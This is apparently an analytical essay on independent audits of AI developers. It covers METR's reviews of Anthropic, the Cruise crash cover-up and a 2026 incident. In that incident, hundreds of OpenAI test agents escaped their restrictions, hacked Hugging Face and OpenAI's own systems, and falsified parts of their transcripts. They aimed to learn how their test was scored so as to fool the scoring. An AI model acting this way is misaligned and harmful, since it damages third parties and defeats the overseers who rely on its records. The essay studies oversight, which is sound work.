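Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. In an early one, it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a catastrophe later. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams and sample data from its tests. It also answered questions in writing and let METR interview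 key employees.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it. An auditor looking for misconduct would have asked some of the same questions. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives almost by instinct, without any written reasoning for Anthropic's tests to pick up. The final version of the review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime.

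METR was harsher in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too crude, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the report and also reviewed the planned changes, but it advised readers to consult its review of the original, where they could still see its objections after Anthropic made the corrections.

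So METR was willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it needed, but its agreement with the company determined whether it could publish the criticism. Companies had previously required METR to submit some evaluations for approval, but they had no such right over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers. METR called this a meaningful improvement but warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

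On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic could still have blocked the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion.

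A company's veto can mislead readers even when it goes unused, because they see only the reviews the company allowed and may never hear of one it blocked. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also choose milder words. Jurkovic and colleagues partly addressed this problem by disclosing the veto and describing what had changed.

They had agreed to do that review before Anthropic offered METR better terms. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because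 some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the six could use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

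The pledged work is close to an audit for misconduct, because checking whether a company keeps its commitments can reveal that it has knowingly broken them. METR's first large published work after the announcement had a different purpose.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the October announcement. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

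*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The team worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR never asked to try the unreleased models and got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

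Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has succeeded. It is very uncertain, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well.

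Including models from other developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Someone outside the company could have calculated a ratio from released models alone. The team also had scores for models Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. With the newer models included, a lasting change of pace looked more plausible than a single jump. A company can use a model to build its successor for months before customers hear of either, so an outsider who watches only launches will learn of such changes late.

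The interviews showed why METR could not simply ask employees how much faster they were working. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run that tests it. One researcher said AI had led people to try ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

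METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but much less sure of the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to.

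### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The team found that what Anthropic had told the public in August differed from what it had written privately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public report, in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster. Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI.

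Brinsa quotes both versions and describes METR's comment on them.

| Source | How much AI was speeding up research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | Best estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's comment | One of the private report's leading indicators implied 1.97, so "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two" |

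METR reached a related conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment. It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold, meant to give notice before the danger becomes serious.

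The difference might reflect honest uncertainty. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower still, so the public sentence matched what the company considered most likely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote in response to METR's assessment that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that the size of the effect was hard to determine precisely. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

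METR's later estimate does not prove the August statement wrong either, because the two make different comparisons. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's overall pace with its past pace, including any gains from hiring or better methods. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

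That figure is below two, but it assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period. If AI had already made research 20% faster then, today's pace without AI would be 1.2/1.2 = 1, and AI would have multiplied it by exactly two. A small change in an assumption that nobody can check precisely is enough to raise the estimate to two, which is a good reason to doubt firm statements in either direction, including Anthropic's.

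The difference might also be selective emphasis. A company that thinks there is a 40% chance it has passed a threshold can truthfully say that it probably hasn't. But if it leaves out the 40% figure, readers will assume it is much surer than it is. Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about risk in the public report, so careful readers had some warning. But they did not learn that the estimate was close to two, or that the company thought it might already be higher.

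Trade secrecy is a weak explanation for leaving this out. Competitors would learn little from hearing the figure might be above two, and by November Anthropic was willing to let METR publish the sentence. The information could have become less sensitive in those three months, but it was most useful to the public in August.

To call this misconduct, an auditor would need evidence that someone at Anthropic knew the public version would mislead readers and released it anyway. The motive is unclear, since a company may want to stay within a limit it set for itself but may also want investors to know how fast it is moving. In September, Amodei publicly named the speed of AI-assisted research as his first concern, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to hide it. Anthropic also gave METR the private report and did not use its redaction rights to suppress the comparison.

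Based on the published evidence, the omission is best described as selective emphasis. Drafts of the public report would be the most useful further evidence. If an editor cut the sentence to save space, or because a summary did not need it, the omission was careless. If colleagues warned that the shorter version would mislead people and a manager kept it because it would, the omission would meet the definition of misconduct.

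The case shows why it helps to have someone read both versions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the public report for revealing a great deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He found it moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". The public has to presume this, but METR could compare the texts. Anthropic had left something out, though it was less serious than the worst.

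### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR's approach to such work, published on 14 October, allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also share its broadest conclusions freely. It reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk.

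METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss. The material it saw but could not describe publicly included important intermediate measures, estimates of progress from better methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it kept these details confidential because they might help its competitors move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that withholding them made METR's work harder to check but argued that they were commercially sensitive.

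The explanation is plausible for much of this material. A competitor that knew which methods had worked best at Anthropic could copy them, and faster competitors might make AI development more dangerous as well as less profitable for Anthropic. But Anthropic alone decided what the explanation covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed only what would help a rival or also evidence that would have raised awkward questions.

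METR could have helped with that, because it saw the text before and after. In 2025 Anthropic had asked it to judge the redactions in the sabotage report. METR considered whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two organisations. It found the redactions small and justified. It also persuaded Anthropic to summarise some of the missing evidence about how its models differed.

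METR gave no such endorsement in November 2026. It recorded Anthropic's reason and wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An auditor could improve on this by giving an opinion on every important redaction, as METR did in 2025. A statement such as "We have seen this passage and agree that it is a trade secret" would reassure readers without revealing the passage.

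The reviews also suggest that better access can lead to heavier redaction. Anthropic had a complete veto over the review of 20 October but removed nothing from it, whereas it removed most of the key evidence from the assessment that METR published two weeks later. The October reviewers had read one document, while the assessment team had spent weeks with internal data and could have revealed far more confidential information. Counting redactions would therefore make the shallower review look more open.

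The redactions matter most when METR might be wrong. METR had to weigh evidence that, by its own account, had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous. The European Commission could correct FTI's verdict on X's advertising archive because FTI had published its reasoning, but nobody could correct METR in the same way from the public text. News coverage gave readers even less detail. AP (2026) reported in its opening summary that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but gave no range there.

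Cotra (2026) had raised a broader version of this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. An accountant can keep records confidential because readers know roughly what an accountant does with them, but readers of METR's assessment have no familiar method to trust in place of the evidence.

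Cotra's argument applies more strongly to estimates of risk than to findings of misconduct. Whether a company hid a training run is a question of fact, and an auditor could answer it convincingly without publishing what the run was for. But the auditor would still have to describe enough of the evidence for a regulator or court to act on it. Giving regulators and courts the full text of METR's report, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would let them check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

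### How independent METR was

Anthropic chose METR and could stop working with it. In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this alone prevents METR from acting as a real check, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

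METR acknowledged this pressure in the assessment, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions, as it had criticised the staff survey in May. There is no sign that it held back on those points, but readers can't tell whether it withheld other criticisms.

Money was less of a problem because METR took no fee and so had no contract income to lose at Anthropic. The free tokens were a benefit, but METR used them largely for the assessment. METR does depend on developers for access to the models it studies, and it would have little to evaluate if no leading developer let it in. Removing payment therefore reduces the developer's influence less than it did in Gujarat, where any auditor the researchers assigned to a plant could enter it.

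Personal ties are another source of influence. SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many people at METR, since an accountant should not audit someone they have lived with or dated. During the assessment, METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

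Disclosure and a second reader are sensible remedies, but they do not remove the incentive. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and the companies they evaluate are among the most likely to want to hire them. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after examining it would help, though it might also discourage good people from doing the work.

The clearest weakness was that Anthropic could narrow the assessment after it had begun. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through.

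METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not reacting to an adverse finding. Anthropic already knew the figures, so it could have guessed what METR would find. It may equally have decided that the figures were too sensitive or that the work would take too long. The public knows that METR planned to check the division of computing power and that Anthropic stopped the check, but has learned nothing more about the division itself.

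This was also the part of the plan closest to an audit for misconduct. An auditor with the computing records can test a developer's claim that it devotes a certain share of its resources to safety. This check resembles the compute accounting that Brundage and colleagues recommend for finding hidden training runs. With guaranteed access, METR could have finished the check, or reported that Anthropic had breached a duty by refusing.

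Anthropic's conduct affected each part of the exposure probability differently. Anthropic gave METR access to the private August wording, METR noticed the difference, and Anthropic let METR report it. METR could not see how computing power was divided, so its skill made no difference there. If the redacted evidence contained anything troubling, METR had every chance to find it but could describe it only to a limited extent.

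### What employees told the evaluators

An auditor who wants to know whether a company acted knowingly often depends on what employees say. OpenAI's terms with another evaluator show how a company can let outsiders talk to staff and still control what those outsiders publish.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR and three other organisations. One of the three, Apollo Research, is to place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

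Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI when an employee gets something wrong or an evaluator misunderstands a remark, but it works poorly for misconduct. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered staff to leave out a bad test result, and no document records the order. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account before publishing it, which would alert the company and might reveal who had talked. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn only that it had refused to confirm something.

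An auditor could avoid some of this by using an employee's remark as a lead and finding the evidence elsewhere, such as in the original test logs. A stronger arrangement would let the auditor report the employee's statement to a regulator in confidence, without asking the company first.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. METR's first assessment will be fairly narrow, covering misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR is to set its own priorities within that run and have access to copies of the model, its training records and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring.

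### What companies do with evaluators' findings

Anthropic had no legal duty to act on METR's conclusions, and the record of other evaluations suggests that such a duty might matter. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings.

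The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard. They judged the hazards by the standards in the developers' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would therefore appear among the 86%. The true share of ignored findings could be much lower, but the size of the difference can't be determined from the study.

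It does show how little an outsider can verify. If a company fixes a fault without saying so, nobody outside can test the fix, and other developers with the same fault do not learn from it. Silence also helps a company that wants to ignore a finding, because outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed the fault.

The researchers found some documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but binding government action in only one case. Many of the findings concerned hazards that broke no law, so regulators may have had nothing to enforce. Still, a developer looking at this record would not expect a bad evaluation to lead to a penalty.

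METR's reviews contain better evidence that Anthropic responded, though the changes were mostly to the company's documents. Anthropic corrected its 2025 sabotage report during the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a February version of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a revised version that Anthropic sent three weeks later. These corrections made the company's claims more accurate, which is valuable if the worry is that Anthropic might mislead people. The Belfer study would not count them as responses, because rewriting a report does not change the model or its safeguards.

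A developer's repairs need checking even when they are documented. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting production but METR has not verified this. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those for food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. Anthropic could adopt a modest version by publishing a reply to each of METR's recommendations and letting METR return to see what had changed.

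### A developer that volunteered

Much of what METR learned depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company shared the private report, let employees talk and allowed METR to publish an unflattering comparison. This shows that outsiders can spend eleven weeks with a leading developer's sensitive data and still publish criticism of that developer. It will also be harder for another company to argue that such access is impossible.

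METR's work inside Anthropic does not show how well METR would do against a developer determined to hide something. Such a developer could have supplied only the public report, sent rehearsed employees to the interviews, or ended the arrangement when the questions became awkward. METR would then have had no contradiction to find and no power to demand the unpublished version. Volkswagen answered regulators' questions for more than a year while its staff concealed the software that explained the emissions results.

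Although Anthropic showed goodwill, it stopped the check on computing power and removed most of the strongest evidence. A better test would cover a subject the developer would rather not have examined and use an evaluator it could not dismiss.

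## Investigations after an incident: Cruise and OpenAI

At Anthropic, METR had to work out for itself what was worth examining. An investigator looking into a crash or a break-in starts with a date, a place and often a victim who kept records. If all the evidence of a serious event is in one day's logs, an auditor who reads the logs of 10 random working days out of 250 has a 4% chance of including that day, whereas an investigator who knows the date reads that day's logs first.

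But the company also knows which day matters. It has more reason to cooperate, because some of the facts are already public and a lie could easily be exposed, and more reason to hide the rest, because its licence or the outcome of a lawsuit or criminal case may depend on them.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

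The next day, Cruise employees met with city officials, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety nationally, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the taxis. They planned to play a video of the crash without explaining what it showed. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in some meetings, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA and showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging began.

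The DMV said it first learned from another government agency that the taxi had moved again. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video on 3 October. Even if it had, its employees knew the most important fact about the crash and relied on officials to notice it themselves.

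### An investigator paid by the company

Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong in its dealings with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But it concluded that the evidence it had seen did not show that Cruise meant to deceive regulators.

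California's Public Utilities Commission settled with Cruise for $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million that September over its incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and would avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms of the deal. These penalties came to about $2.1 million, and losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more.

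Quinn Emanuel was candid about what happened. It reported that 100 people knew, which a firm that wanted only to protect its client is unlikely to have reported. It was more generous about why it happened. Cruise had most to lose on the question of intent, because prosecutors were still investigating. The criminal case does not prove the firm wrong, since the firm was judging the company's conduct as a whole and Cruise's admission concerned one written report. Still, the admission ten months later would have surprised anyone who had read only the firm's conclusion.

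The regulators had powers that a hired investigator lacks. The DMV could demand the video and take the taxis off the road, and it did both within about three weeks of the crash. NHTSA already required companies to report such crashes in writing, so Cruise's omission created a false record that prosecutors could act on. If Cruise had communicated with regulators only by video call, prosecutors would have had to prove what had appeared on screen.

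### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking abilities OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's own monitoring had caught an autonomous system of AI agents and that the company had told the police. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack.

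OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found stolen passwords that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

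OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 21 July. It described the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team's alert came six days after the attack had ended and concerned the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems, but readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had spotted the attack. The announcement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side, so the wording was selective at worst.

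In *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Smith relays a Reuters report that OpenAI took several days to link its agents to the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's timeline later confirmed the delay.

More came out over the next five weeks.

| Date | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models had attacked Hugging Face |
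| 28 July | The agents had also got into four accounts on other services, and the more capable model was a research prototype never meant for release |
| Early August | The agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems before they attacked Hugging Face |
| 26 August | Staff had seen warning signs in late May and June |

OpenAI made the early August disclosure at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had investigated an outage in early July, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed work. The agents were exchanging messages again two days later.

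Finally, OpenAI disclosed that it had seen warning signs before the July outage. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. It concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

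OpenAI's disclosure of what its staff saw in May and June is better evidence of candour than its disclosure of its role in the attack. OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had the name of its server. Outsiders had no such evidence of what the staff saw, so OpenAI could more easily have kept that secret, though it may have expected the facts to emerge anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week, and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

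### METR's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI added one of these, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

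METR was therefore not asked about the matters most relevant to misconduct. The agreed period began after the sighting in late May and ended before the agents broke into OpenAI's network. It included the alarm of 27 June, but METR's questions were about what the agents did, not why the staff let them continue. METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

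As at Anthropic, METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, although METR's private version quoted more than 100. METR stated that, apart from the removals described in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

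METR also wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. It stood by its findings, but a regulator that could compel access would not have had to make this trade-off.

### How METR found out what was missing

On the first visit, OpenAI gave METR about 80 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, followed by about 200 more. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR also received a copy of the agents' message board, which it could use to check whether the transcripts were complete.

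METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

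METR had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI had preferred to go ahead with the data METR already had and have the report describe the gaps, because collecting the rest would take too long. After the test showed how large the gaps were, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that METR could follow. When METR repeated its test on the larger set, it traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, six of them less directly.

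METR learned only on its third visit, from the new data, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all the falsification was small and experimental. An earlier search of the smaller set had missed it. If METR had left after the two days originally planned, its answer to the question about concealment would have been seriously incomplete.

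METR had no list from outside the company, unlike the French researcher who checked X's advertising archive, because OpenAI supplied both the message board and the transcripts. METR could ask for data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. Its test was good at catching an incomplete selection, but a company could have deceived it by removing the same episode from both records. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, and it would have been risky because Hugging Face had its own logs.

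### What METR added to OpenAI's account

METR confirmed that two OpenAI models were behind the attack. It attributed about 95% of the agents to a research prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. METR's only evidence that OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype was the company's own statement. METR could not query the prototype because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

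The report gave the first detailed account of the scale. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face had described a swarm from the start, and OpenAI's first announcement had given no number of agents, but Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) said that people had previously believed there were only one or two.

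METR corrected OpenAI's account of the models' motive. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Many were already convinced that their tasks were impossible. This changes what OpenAI has to fix, because hiding the solutions better would not stop models that are trying to fool the scoring system.

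METR did not know why a large share of the agents suddenly stopped on 12 July, or whether any had falsified their records too well for it to notice. There was far more text than three people could read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators used the tool that was available, but an auditor examining a developer's model would do better to check the main findings with a model from another company.

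METR's report leaves open whether anyone at OpenAI committed misconduct. The attack was not misconduct in the sense used here, because no one at the company intended it. The decision of 27 June looks like bad judgement by people who did not understand what they were seeing. It would be more serious if managers had known that the agents were repeatedly escaping their restrictions and had still assured others that the agents were contained. The only public evidence of what managers knew is OpenAI's account. An investigator would need the messages between the team that saw the agents in May and the leaders who approved the restart in July to check that account. A state attorney general can demand those messages, but METR could not.

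### Anthropic's disclosure and the European Commission

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, other developers reported incidents of their own. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and Meta said that one of its models had also hacked real systems. Publicity about the attack may have prompted the companies to search their logs, or made it easier to admit what they already knew. These incidents became public only because the companies chose to report them.

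The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). That article summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which broke the story in October. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

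On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the companies' replies, which are not public. Neither company responded immediately to Bloomberg's request for comment.

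The Commission has the power to fine the companies but may not be able to use it here, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have less power over a model that escapes during a test than over the same model once it is on sale.

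### Would a routine audit have found it?

More than 100 Cruise insiders knew about the dragging, but the DMV learned of it from another agency. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack by OpenAI's agents, made the attack public, and OpenAI identified its agents as responsible. OpenAI then disclosed the warning signs its staff had missed. Anthropic and Meta were each the first to disclose their own incidents publicly. In these cases, outside investigators arrived after the central fact was known and mostly established its extent and causes.

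A routine audit would probably have found Cruise's omission, because an auditor could have compared the video of the company's worst crash with its report to NHTSA. But an annual audit might have taken place months later, whereas the DMV had the full video 11 days after the crash. The delay would have mattered because Cruise's cars were still on the road.

An annual audit would not have stopped a three-day attack on Hugging Face, but an auditor inside OpenAI that spring would have had a better chance of finding the weaknesses that led to it. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests, and that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor could have found this gap in coverage by comparing a list of tests with a list of what the system monitored. After 27 June, the auditor could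 also have asked why a test had continued after an alarm.

Evaluators already knew that agents behaved this way. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated their developers' intentions. After the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. An auditor could then check whether a company had acted on the smaller incidents before a larger one occurred.

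In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found no case in which an agent alerted a human, and between three and six in which one briefly considered doing so.

Both investigations began because someone outside the company had suffered harm and could show it. Cruise could not deny that there had been a crash, and OpenAI could not have erased Hugging Face's logs. When a developer hides a training run or withholds a bad test result, there is no outside victim to raise the alarm. Unless an employee speaks up, an auditor who looks without being prompted may be the only outsider who could find the misconduct.

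## Whether the audit rules of 2026 meet the conditions

In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring AI developers to give auditors access before anything has gone wrong. Its audits begin in 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors much sooner. Neither the law nor the promise specifies how deep an audit must go, and that depth largely determines whether an audit could catch a company that lies.

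### Four grades of audit

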